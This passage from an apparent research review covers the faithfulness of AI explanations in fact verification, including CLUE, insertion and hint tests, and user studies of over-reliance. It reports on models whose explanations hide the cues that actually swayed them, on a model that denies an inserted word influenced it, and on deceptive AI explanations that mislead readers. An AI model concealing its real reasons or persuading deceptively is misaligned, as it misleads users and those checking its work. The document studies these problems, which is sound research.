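| Qwen, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE beat the baseline in every row, and steering always helped. But even the best correlation, 0.102, accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much the uncertainty changed. Each score is based on 7,200 altered inputs, so a correlation below about 0.023 could easily be due to chance. On HealthVer, only Qwen with steering exceeds that threshold. The true threshold is probably higher, because the inputs are not independent but variations on 600 claims.

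Much of CLUE's advantage comes from the baseline's negative scores, which mean that its explanations tended to mention words that had changed the uncertainty less than average. CLUE mostly removed that tendency. Using three pieces of evidence instead of two raised Qwen's baseline score on HealthVer from −0.028 to 0.08, a larger gain than CLUE achieved with two pieces. CLUE with steering reached 0.13 with three pieces. A version of Qwen trained to reason at length scored highest, with 0.12 for the baseline and 0.18 for CLUE with steering.

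Giving the model the right spans doesn't ensure that it uses them. Qwen's explanations on HealthVer covered 33% of the supplied pairs without steering and 44% with it, and OLMo's covered 10% and 23%.

### Where the conflicts come from

CLUE's explanations also depend on GPT-4o, which is not the model being explained. If GPT-4o labels two spans as conflicting, the explanation will probably report a conflict, even if Qwen treated the spans as compatible. Using Qwen instead of GPT-4o to label the spans lowered Qwen's faithfulness score from 0.033 to 0.025 on HealthVer and from 0.102 to 0.076 on DRUID. Sun and colleagues attribute this to noisier labels. One could still argue for using Qwen's own labels, since Qwen's mistakes about how two spans relate may contribute to its uncertainty.

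Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs of spans by hand and found that GPT-4o had labelled 86% of them correctly. In 35 pairs, at least one span was a fragment, such as "D" for "vitamin D" or a bare "is not". Most of the errors were pairs that agreed but that GPT-4o labelled as unrelated, often because of such fragments. Of the 21 wrong labels, 13 appeared in the written explanations.

CLUE's way of choosing spans also has two weaknesses. It takes them from the most influential attention head in the model's last layer, and this kind of attention display came last in the tests on questions such as the one about Newport County's headquarters. It also picks that head for its effect on the verdict rather than on the uncertainty, although a pair of spans can strongly affect a verdict even when the model has no doubt about it.

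### What twelve readers preferred

Twelve people recruited online each ranked three explanations for ten of the study's 40 claims, without knowing which method had produced which explanation. One explanation came from the baseline and two came from CLUE, one with steering and one without. The table gives the share of first-place rankings each method received.

| Criterion | Baseline (%) | CLUE, both versions (%) |
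|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28.1 | 73.0 |
| Coverage of important points | 27.5 | 72.2 |
| Consistency with the input | 29.0 | 72.1 |
| Lack of redundancy | 25.2 | 76.2 |
| Overall quality | 32.5 | 67.8 |

Sun and colleagues write that people rated CLUE's explanations best about twice as often as the baseline's. But two of the three explanations were CLUE's, so people choosing at random would also have picked CLUE twice as often, or 67% of the time, which matches the result for overall quality. With 120 rankings, anything up to about 75% could be luck, so only the result on redundancy is unlikely to be due to chance.

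The average ranks are also close. For overall quality, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, the baseline averaged 1.97 and the two versions of CLUE averaged 1.91 and 1.93. The raters also agreed little with one another, with 18 of the 20 agreement scores below 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The study therefore gives little reason to think that readers prefer CLUE's explanations.

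### Inserted words and planted hints

Entropy-CCT is one of a family of tests in which researchers deliberately change the input so that they know one thing that did or did not influence the model. Atanasova and colleagues introduced the insertion version in 2023. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researcher inserts "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Nothing else changed, so that word must have caused the new answer. A faithful explanation should mention it, for example by pointing out that people who want to help don't usually hide it. An explanation that mentions only office politics would be unfaithful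 because it omits the word that changed the answer.

The 2023 test considers only insertions that change the answer. A model could do well on it by mentioning every word in the input, whether or not the word mattered. Later versions also count the insertions that made no difference:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | faithful | hides a cause |
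| Answer stayed the same | gives a false cause | faithful |

Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer and the explanation mentions 40 of those words, along with 10 of the 50 words that made no difference. The correlation between influence and mention is

φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.60

A model that mentions everything or nothing scores zero on Phi-CCT. Entropy-CCT is similar, but it uses how much the uncertainty changed instead of whether the answer changed.

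Hint tests, which Turpin and colleagues used in 2023, add a cue to the prompt that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the model switches to A but its explanation gives only other reasons, the explanation has left out the real cause. These tests are closer to the problem of shortcuts in fact verification than inserting "secretly" is, because that word can be a fair reason to change the answer. A teacher's opinion is not evidence, so an explanation that cited it would look bad, and training a model to write convincing explanations rewards leaving it out.

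Researchers have since run hint tests on reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One such paper is *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic.

The results of both tests depend on what counts as a mention. Cheah and colleagues search for forms of the inserted word, which misses paraphrases and could count an explanation that names the word only to dismiss it. Hint tests are sensitive to the same choice, so Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left them out of their comparison of faithfulness tests in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

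These tests are also limited to causes that the researcher added. If a model's explanation is correct that "secretly" changed its answer, we still don't know why the model gave its original answer about Jordan.

### Whether different tests measure the same thing

Other tests interfere with the explanation instead of the question. They suit chains of thought, in which the reasoning comes first and the answer is supposed to depend on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues used four:

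- Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer early.
- Insert a mistake into one step and have the model continue from there.
- Reword the first part of the reasoning without changing its meaning.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, the model should become less confident in its original answer after every change except the rewording. These tests don't work on CLUE's explanations because the verdict comes first, so changing the explanation can't affect the verdict.

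All of these are tests of "contextual" faithfulness, in which the researcher changes only the text. "Parametric" tests change the model itself. The researcher takes one step of the reasoning, adjusts the model's parameters to erase the knowledge in that step, and asks the question again. If a model labels the election claim "refuted" because its parameters encode that Biden won, erasing that fact should change the verdict. The score is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. This method can remove knowledge that no edit to the prompt could, but it misses any fact that influenced the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

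The two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same piece of reasoning. To see how they are related, Sun, Wang and colleagues trained models to do well on one test and checked whether they improved on the others. For each question, a model wrote several chains of thought. The researchers scored these on the chosen test and trained the model towards the chain with the highest score and, in some runs, away from the one with the lowest. They used three models of four to eight billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about science and one about logic.

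Training on a contextual test raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases, though by very different amounts. On the science questions, training on the test that replaces reasoning with symbols gave 83% of the gain from training on the parametric test itself, while training on the test that inserts mistakes gave about a fifth. Training on the parametric test improved contextual scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions.

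The four contextual tests agreed less well with one another. Training on one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions, compared with 36 expected by chance. Some conflict is expected, because a model whose answer changes easily will do well when a researcher inserts a mistake but badly when a researcher only rewords the text.

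Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that these tests capture different properties, so a gain on one can be misleading. When they read the improved reasoning, they found that parametric training had made the models state relevant facts more explicitly, while contextual training had mostly brought the reasoning into line with the answer. All the gains were small. Direct training raised the parametric score by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

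Their results show how the tests relate to one another but not which test is right, because nobody knows the true reasons behind the models' answers. One response is to create cases where the true reason is known. Sun and colleagues report that in 2025 Zaman and Srivastava edited models to produce matched pairs of chains of thought, one faithful and one not, and checked whether each test scored the faithful one higher. Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that many faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. The same objection can be made to LOREN's agreement score.

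### Training models to disclose what influenced them

A test that can detect unfaithful explanations can also serve as a reward in training. Cheah and colleagues did this with insertions and hints. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions a word that changed the answer or omits a word that didn't, and 0 otherwise. They balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer, because a model could otherwise get most of the rewards by never mentioning anything.

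They trained the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 on sentence pairs from e-SNLI and questions about social situations like Jordan's. Before training, the correlation between influence and mention was close to zero. The table shows the correlation after training.

| Trained and tested on | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hints about the answer | 0.664 | 0.607 |

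The improvement also held on datasets the models had not seen, where the correlation was as high as 0.691. The models did not simply copy more of the prompt into their explanations, which would have made the right word more likely to appear.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about as well, but when asked for an explanation, they often wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision, so detecting an influence and disclosing it are apparently separate skills. The two kinds of training are hard to compare exactly because the paper gives the same figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training on hints, which may be a copying error.

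Training a model to disclose one kind of influence did little to improve its disclosure of the other. Llama trained on inserted words reached 0.178 on hints, which is surprising because an inserted adverb has little in common with a teacher's opinion. Llama trained on hints did not improve on inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A model can therefore learn to disclose the influences its training tested for and still omit others, including the untested ones that matter most in fact verification.

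Cheah and colleagues also point out that they labelled which insertions changed the model's answer only once, before training. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's answers drifting towards these outdated labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they classified an insertion as having no influence. Shorter explanations avoid false mentions but give a reader less to check.

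### What CLUE's scores leave open

These findings weaken the case that CLUE's explanations are faithful, because that case rests on Entropy-CCT alone. CLUE scores higher than the baseline on one contextual test, but it might not on another. Its scores of 0.02 to 0.18 with steering also look low beside the 0.4 to 0.66 achieved with training, although the two measures differ and training used balanced data.

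Entropy-CCT has one advantage over LOREN's agreement score, because it changes the input and measures how the model responds. It can show that explanations tend to mention words that affected the model's uncertainty. But it doesn't test the central statement of a CLUE explanation, that the model is unsure because two particular passages disagree. Inserting a random adjective or noun rarely creates or removes a conflict between two pieces of evidence, so an explanation could correctly mention the inserted word and still be wrong about the conflict.

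The score may also reflect how CLUE selects spans more than the model's self-knowledge. If an inserted word attracts attention, CLUE may put it in the prompt, and the model is then likely to mention it because it was instructed to. The prompt also directs the model to reasons in the claim and the evidence, so an explanation that followed the prompt would leave out a hint elsewhere in the model's instructions, even if that hint had swayed the model.

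A more direct test would remove the conflict described in the explanation. In the Churchill example, a researcher could change the first piece of evidence to credit Churchill instead of Cole, then compute the uncertainty again. As a control, the researcher could change "Cardiff" to another city. If the explanation is right, changing Cole to Churchill should lower the uncertainty, say from 0.86 to 0.39, and changing the city should barely affect it. This test resembles comprehensiveness, but it replaces the text identified by the explanation instead of deleting it, so the model's input still contains a normal sentence.

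The result could also reveal a cause of uncertainty that CLUE cannot report. If the model learned in training that people often misattribute this quotation to Churchill, its uncertainty might stay high or even rise once both pieces of evidence credit him. The conflict would then be between the evidence and what the model learned in training, and no pair of spans in the input would show that.

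## Whether explanations help people judge a verdict

An explanation helps a reader judge a verdict if it makes them more likely to accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones. Ratings, such as those Sun and colleagues collected for CLUE, don't measure this. An explanation can also lead people to accept wrong verdicts, which researchers call over-reliance.

### An experiment with 208 readers

In *Show me the evidence*, which also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, Warren and colleagues recruited 208 English speakers online. Each person saw eight claims from DRUID, each with a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5 and a certainty score. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also received an explanation of each verdict, and another received an explanation of the model's uncertainty, written with CLUE's method. A third group received only a sentence restating the verdict and the score.

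Every participant could open two short pieces of evidence with a click. The experiment therefore shows how people use evidence, but not how they would manage without it.

The researchers first planned to ask people whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the system, so the final version instead gave them up to five minutes per claim to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research". The study measured which verdicts people accepted, not whether they could tell true claims from false ones.

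| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (%) | 71.4 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (%) | 32.1 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| People who opened both pieces of evidence for every claim (%) | 55 | 57 | 83 |
| Decisions in which people reported using the evidence (%) | 64.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

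Explanations made no significant difference to which verdicts people accepted. If accepting a correct verdict and declining a wrong one both count as good decisions, the three groups decided well 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of the time. This is a rough measure, because it can be sensible to do more research on a correct verdict. People accepted wrong verdicts four percentage points more often when they saw explanations, but the experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a real effect this small.

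People who saw explanations were less likely to open all the evidence, but they decided about as well as those who didn't. All three groups reported using the evidence more often than any other source, though the uncertainty group reported using the explanation almost as often. Average confidence was nearly the same for correct verdicts (5.8) and wrong ones (5.7).

People relied on the certainty scores more than they should have, accepting 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. They couldn't know that the researchers had chosen the claims so that wrong verdicts had high scores as often as right ones.

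Warren and colleagues also report an overall correlation of 0.43 between people's trust in the system and how often they accepted its verdicts, but negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of the three groups. Both could be true only if the groups differed greatly in their average trust, and they hardly differed, so one set of figures is probably wrong.

An explanation's choice of quotations can expose or obscure a wrong verdict. In one case, the system rated the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics as true, with 73% certainty. The uncertainty explanation quoted the words "Yes, but not all tea bags" from the evidence, which is enough to expose the mistake. The verdict explanation left out this line and quoted the next sentence, which says that most brands use plastic. Its quotations are accurate, but they draw attention away from "all", the false part of the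 claim.

### When a persuasive explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, directly measured how accurately eighty people judged whether claims were true or false. Each of five groups received a different kind of help. The claims came from a game in which players write claims to fool other players. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages per claim and reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

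Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was also much quicker to use, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the passages. The averages hide a large difference between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims that it got wrong:

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
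|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Explanations for and against | 73 | 56 |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or reasoning were wrong. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones.

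Readers who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false but then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. A method such as REFLEX, which cuts contradictory text from explanations, could remove the clue these readers used.

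The table can also be used to estimate when explanations are the better choice. If a model is right in a fraction p of cases, people's accuracy is 87p + 35(1 − p) percent with explanations and 79p + 54(1 − p) percent with passages. The two are equal when p is about 0.70. With a more accurate model than GPT-3.5, explanations would therefore be better on average, provided that people reacted to them in the same way. Each wrong explanation would still mislead people as much, and people who had learned to trust the model might check even less.

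Experiments with deliberately misleading AI show that an explanation can persuade people without being true. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations made people believe false news headlines more and true ones less, lowering their accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with no feedback. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated a model that promoted the theory as more informative than one that debunked it. Corrections afterwards reversed the increase in belief, but a reader who accepts a wrong verdict from a fact-checking system may never receive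 one.

### Whether access to the evidence prevents the harm

Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations did not increase over-reliance because the explanations focused on the evidence and people could check it easily. The findings of Si, Goyal and colleagues only partly support this. Adding the passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but people who had only the passages reached 54%. With 16 people per group, both differences could be due to chance.

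The amount of reading may matter. Ten passages averaging 188 words total nearly 1,900 words, while Warren and colleagues showed two short extracts on the same page as the verdict. Almost two thirds of their participants opened both extracts for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked.

People who open a source may also fail to read it critically. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87% of people used a fact-checking tool at least once, but they still agreed more often with a wrong chatbot when its tone was warm. Warren and colleagues removed the names of their sources, and some participants judged a passage's reliability by whether it contained statistics. Both passages about the tea-bag claim came from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags, which matters more than how many figures the passages contain.

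Showing readers explanations both for and against a claim reduces over-reliance, but can also make their judgements less accurate. In the study by Si, Goyal and colleagues, showing both instead of a single explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, and lowered it from 87% to 73% when the single explanation was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers. The explanation against it correctly gave his rank as fifth, while the one in favour repeated that he ranks third and cited Wikipedia, so readers who saw only these two texts had no way to tell which was true.

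### Briefs that leave the verdict to the reader

In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) gave people background information, but no verdict, before they checked a claim. Each brief, called a QABrief, contains about three questions and their answers. For the claim that Social Security was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the questions include what Social Security is and who invented it.

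To create training data, crowdworkers read articles by professional fact-checkers, wrote questions that retraced the investigation, and searched the web for answers. The researchers then trained BART to write questions for new claims and to answer each one from the top search result.

Crowdworkers with a search bar judged 500 claims as true, false or in between, and the researchers compared their answers with those of professionals. QABriefs increased accuracy by 10% compared with the search bar alone and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to about 7. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage instead did not improve accuracy, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. Graduate students who volunteered for a smaller test, also with a search bar, were more accurate to begin with. QABriefs raised their accuracy by 4% and cut their time by about 20%.

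A brief can't argue people into a wrong verdict, but they can still rely on it too much. When the briefs were written by people, about 45% of crowdworkers never used the search bar, and they were less accurate than those who did. The briefs didn't necessarily cause this, because the workers who skipped the search may have been the careless ones. A brief's answers can also mislead. For a claim that higher courts overturn nearly 80% of decisions by the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, one answer gives a typical reversal rate of around 70% and another gives 2.5 cases per thousand. The two figures must measure different things, but the brief doesn't explain the difference.

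*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support for withholding the verdict. On 122 questions where a model had low confidence, seeing the model's top two answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

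Most participants in these experiments were laypeople, and professionals may have different needs. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. They also cite an earlier study in which written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists.

Above all, the fact-checkers wanted to be able to repeat the system's work. They publish their own checks with enough links and steps for readers to reach the same result, and they expect the same from software. They need to know which sources the system searched, which search terms it used, and why it chose its evidence. They prefer primary sources such as court documents and official statistics, while most research systems use Wikipedia or news articles.

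They also wanted explanations to point to specific parts of the evidence, such as a passage in a document or a moment in a video. One journalist would click through to every source to check that it supported what the AI had written. Several found certainty scores unhelpful. One asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean, and another wanted the system to give the reason for any uncertainty, for example that a report's author had a history of retracted papers.

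Some fact-checking organisations publish verdicts of a sentence or more instead of a single label, so they can say which parts of a claim are true and which are false. LOREN's phrase verdicts would suit that practice, but they would not meet the demand for repeatable work because they leave out how the system found its evidence. FOLK comes closer to meeting that demand, since it records its questions and the search results that answer them.

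Only three of the ten interviewees raised themes that the researchers classed as faithfulness, and they disagreed. Some would accept an easy-to-follow explanation even if it doesn't represent the software's inner workings. Another worried that the system might be "hallucinating the methodology". The fact-checkers' own articles are also incomplete records, presenting a straight path through research that was often chaotic, and several interviewees struggled to describe how they finally reach a verdict. But a reader of these articles can repeat the published steps and test the conclusion, however the journalist first reached it.

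These are stated needs from ten people, not evidence about what would improve their decisions.

### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Readers can't always use a faithful explanation. One journalist in *Show Me the Work* had received a 20-page academic paper on how a claim-detection tool worked. She praised the transparency but had no idea what the paper meant. The uncertainty explanations in the 2026 experiment had a milder form of this problem. One treated "support" in the claim and "owners" in the evidence as an important pair, and a participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused". However, that experiment can't show what faithful explanations achieve, because CLUE's faithfulness scores are low and the researchers edited the texts by hand.

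An explanation can also be accurate but leave out what the reader needs. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *eTracer* with 30 people, who decided whether to cite sentences from AI-written answers. Some sentences had only supporting evidence in the source documents, while others also had contradicting evidence, so the right decision was not to cite them as written. Human annotators chose all the highlights, so none of the differences came from a model's mistakes.

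| What people saw | Correct decisions on contradicted sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| Source documents without highlights | 27.9 |
| Supporting sentences in green | 23.4 |
| Supporting sentences in green, contradicting ones in red | 51.9 |

Correctly highlighting the supporting evidence in green did not help people notice a contradiction. It may even have led them to think there was nothing else to find, though the drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 23.4% could be chance. Highlighting the contradicting sentences as well more than doubled accuracy. Part of that gain may come from the colour, because a person could reject every sentence with a red highlight without reading further. A system that faithfully displayed the sentences behind a "supported" verdict would give readers something similar to the green highlights, and if it had missed a contradiction, they might miss it too.

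Highlights in an answer carry a similar risk. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlighting key facts let people check AI answers about 15 seconds faster, but made them more likely to believe the answers were right.

### A comparison still to be made

No study from 2024 or later seems to have compared marked false phrases, highlighted sentences and written explanations with human readers on the same claims. The experiment by Chu and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only highlights. A direct comparison would give every group the same claim, verdict and evidence, and vary only the explanation. For the claim about Joe Torre, the groups might see the following:

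| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Highlighted sentence | The sentence in the evidence that gives Torre's rank |
| Written explanation | "Torre ranks fifth in career wins as a manager, not third, so the claim is false." |
| Marked phrase | "third": refuted, evidence gives "fifth" |

Readers would decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither, and say how confident they are. They would also mark any false words and write the correction, which would show whether they had understood the error or just accepted the verdict. The researchers would report readers' accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts, along with how long readers took and how often they opened the full evidence.

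Wrong verdicts need the most care, because each kind of explanation fails differently. If a system wrongly labels the Torre claim "supported", a phrase display would mark every phrase as supported, including "third". If it wrongly refutes a true claim, the display would show a specific false correction, which a reader could check quickly against the evidence but might also find convincing. The test should include both kinds of mistake. It should also include claims such as "Trump defeated Biden", where no single phrase is false, because using only claims with one wrong word would favour the phrase display.

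The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% on wrong verdicts takes nearly 400 independent judgements per group, for the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. Several judgements from one person are not independent, so the number needed would be higher if each person judged more than one claim. The experiment should also use at least dozens of claims, because with only eight, as in the 2026 experiment, one unusually easy or confusing claim could change the result.
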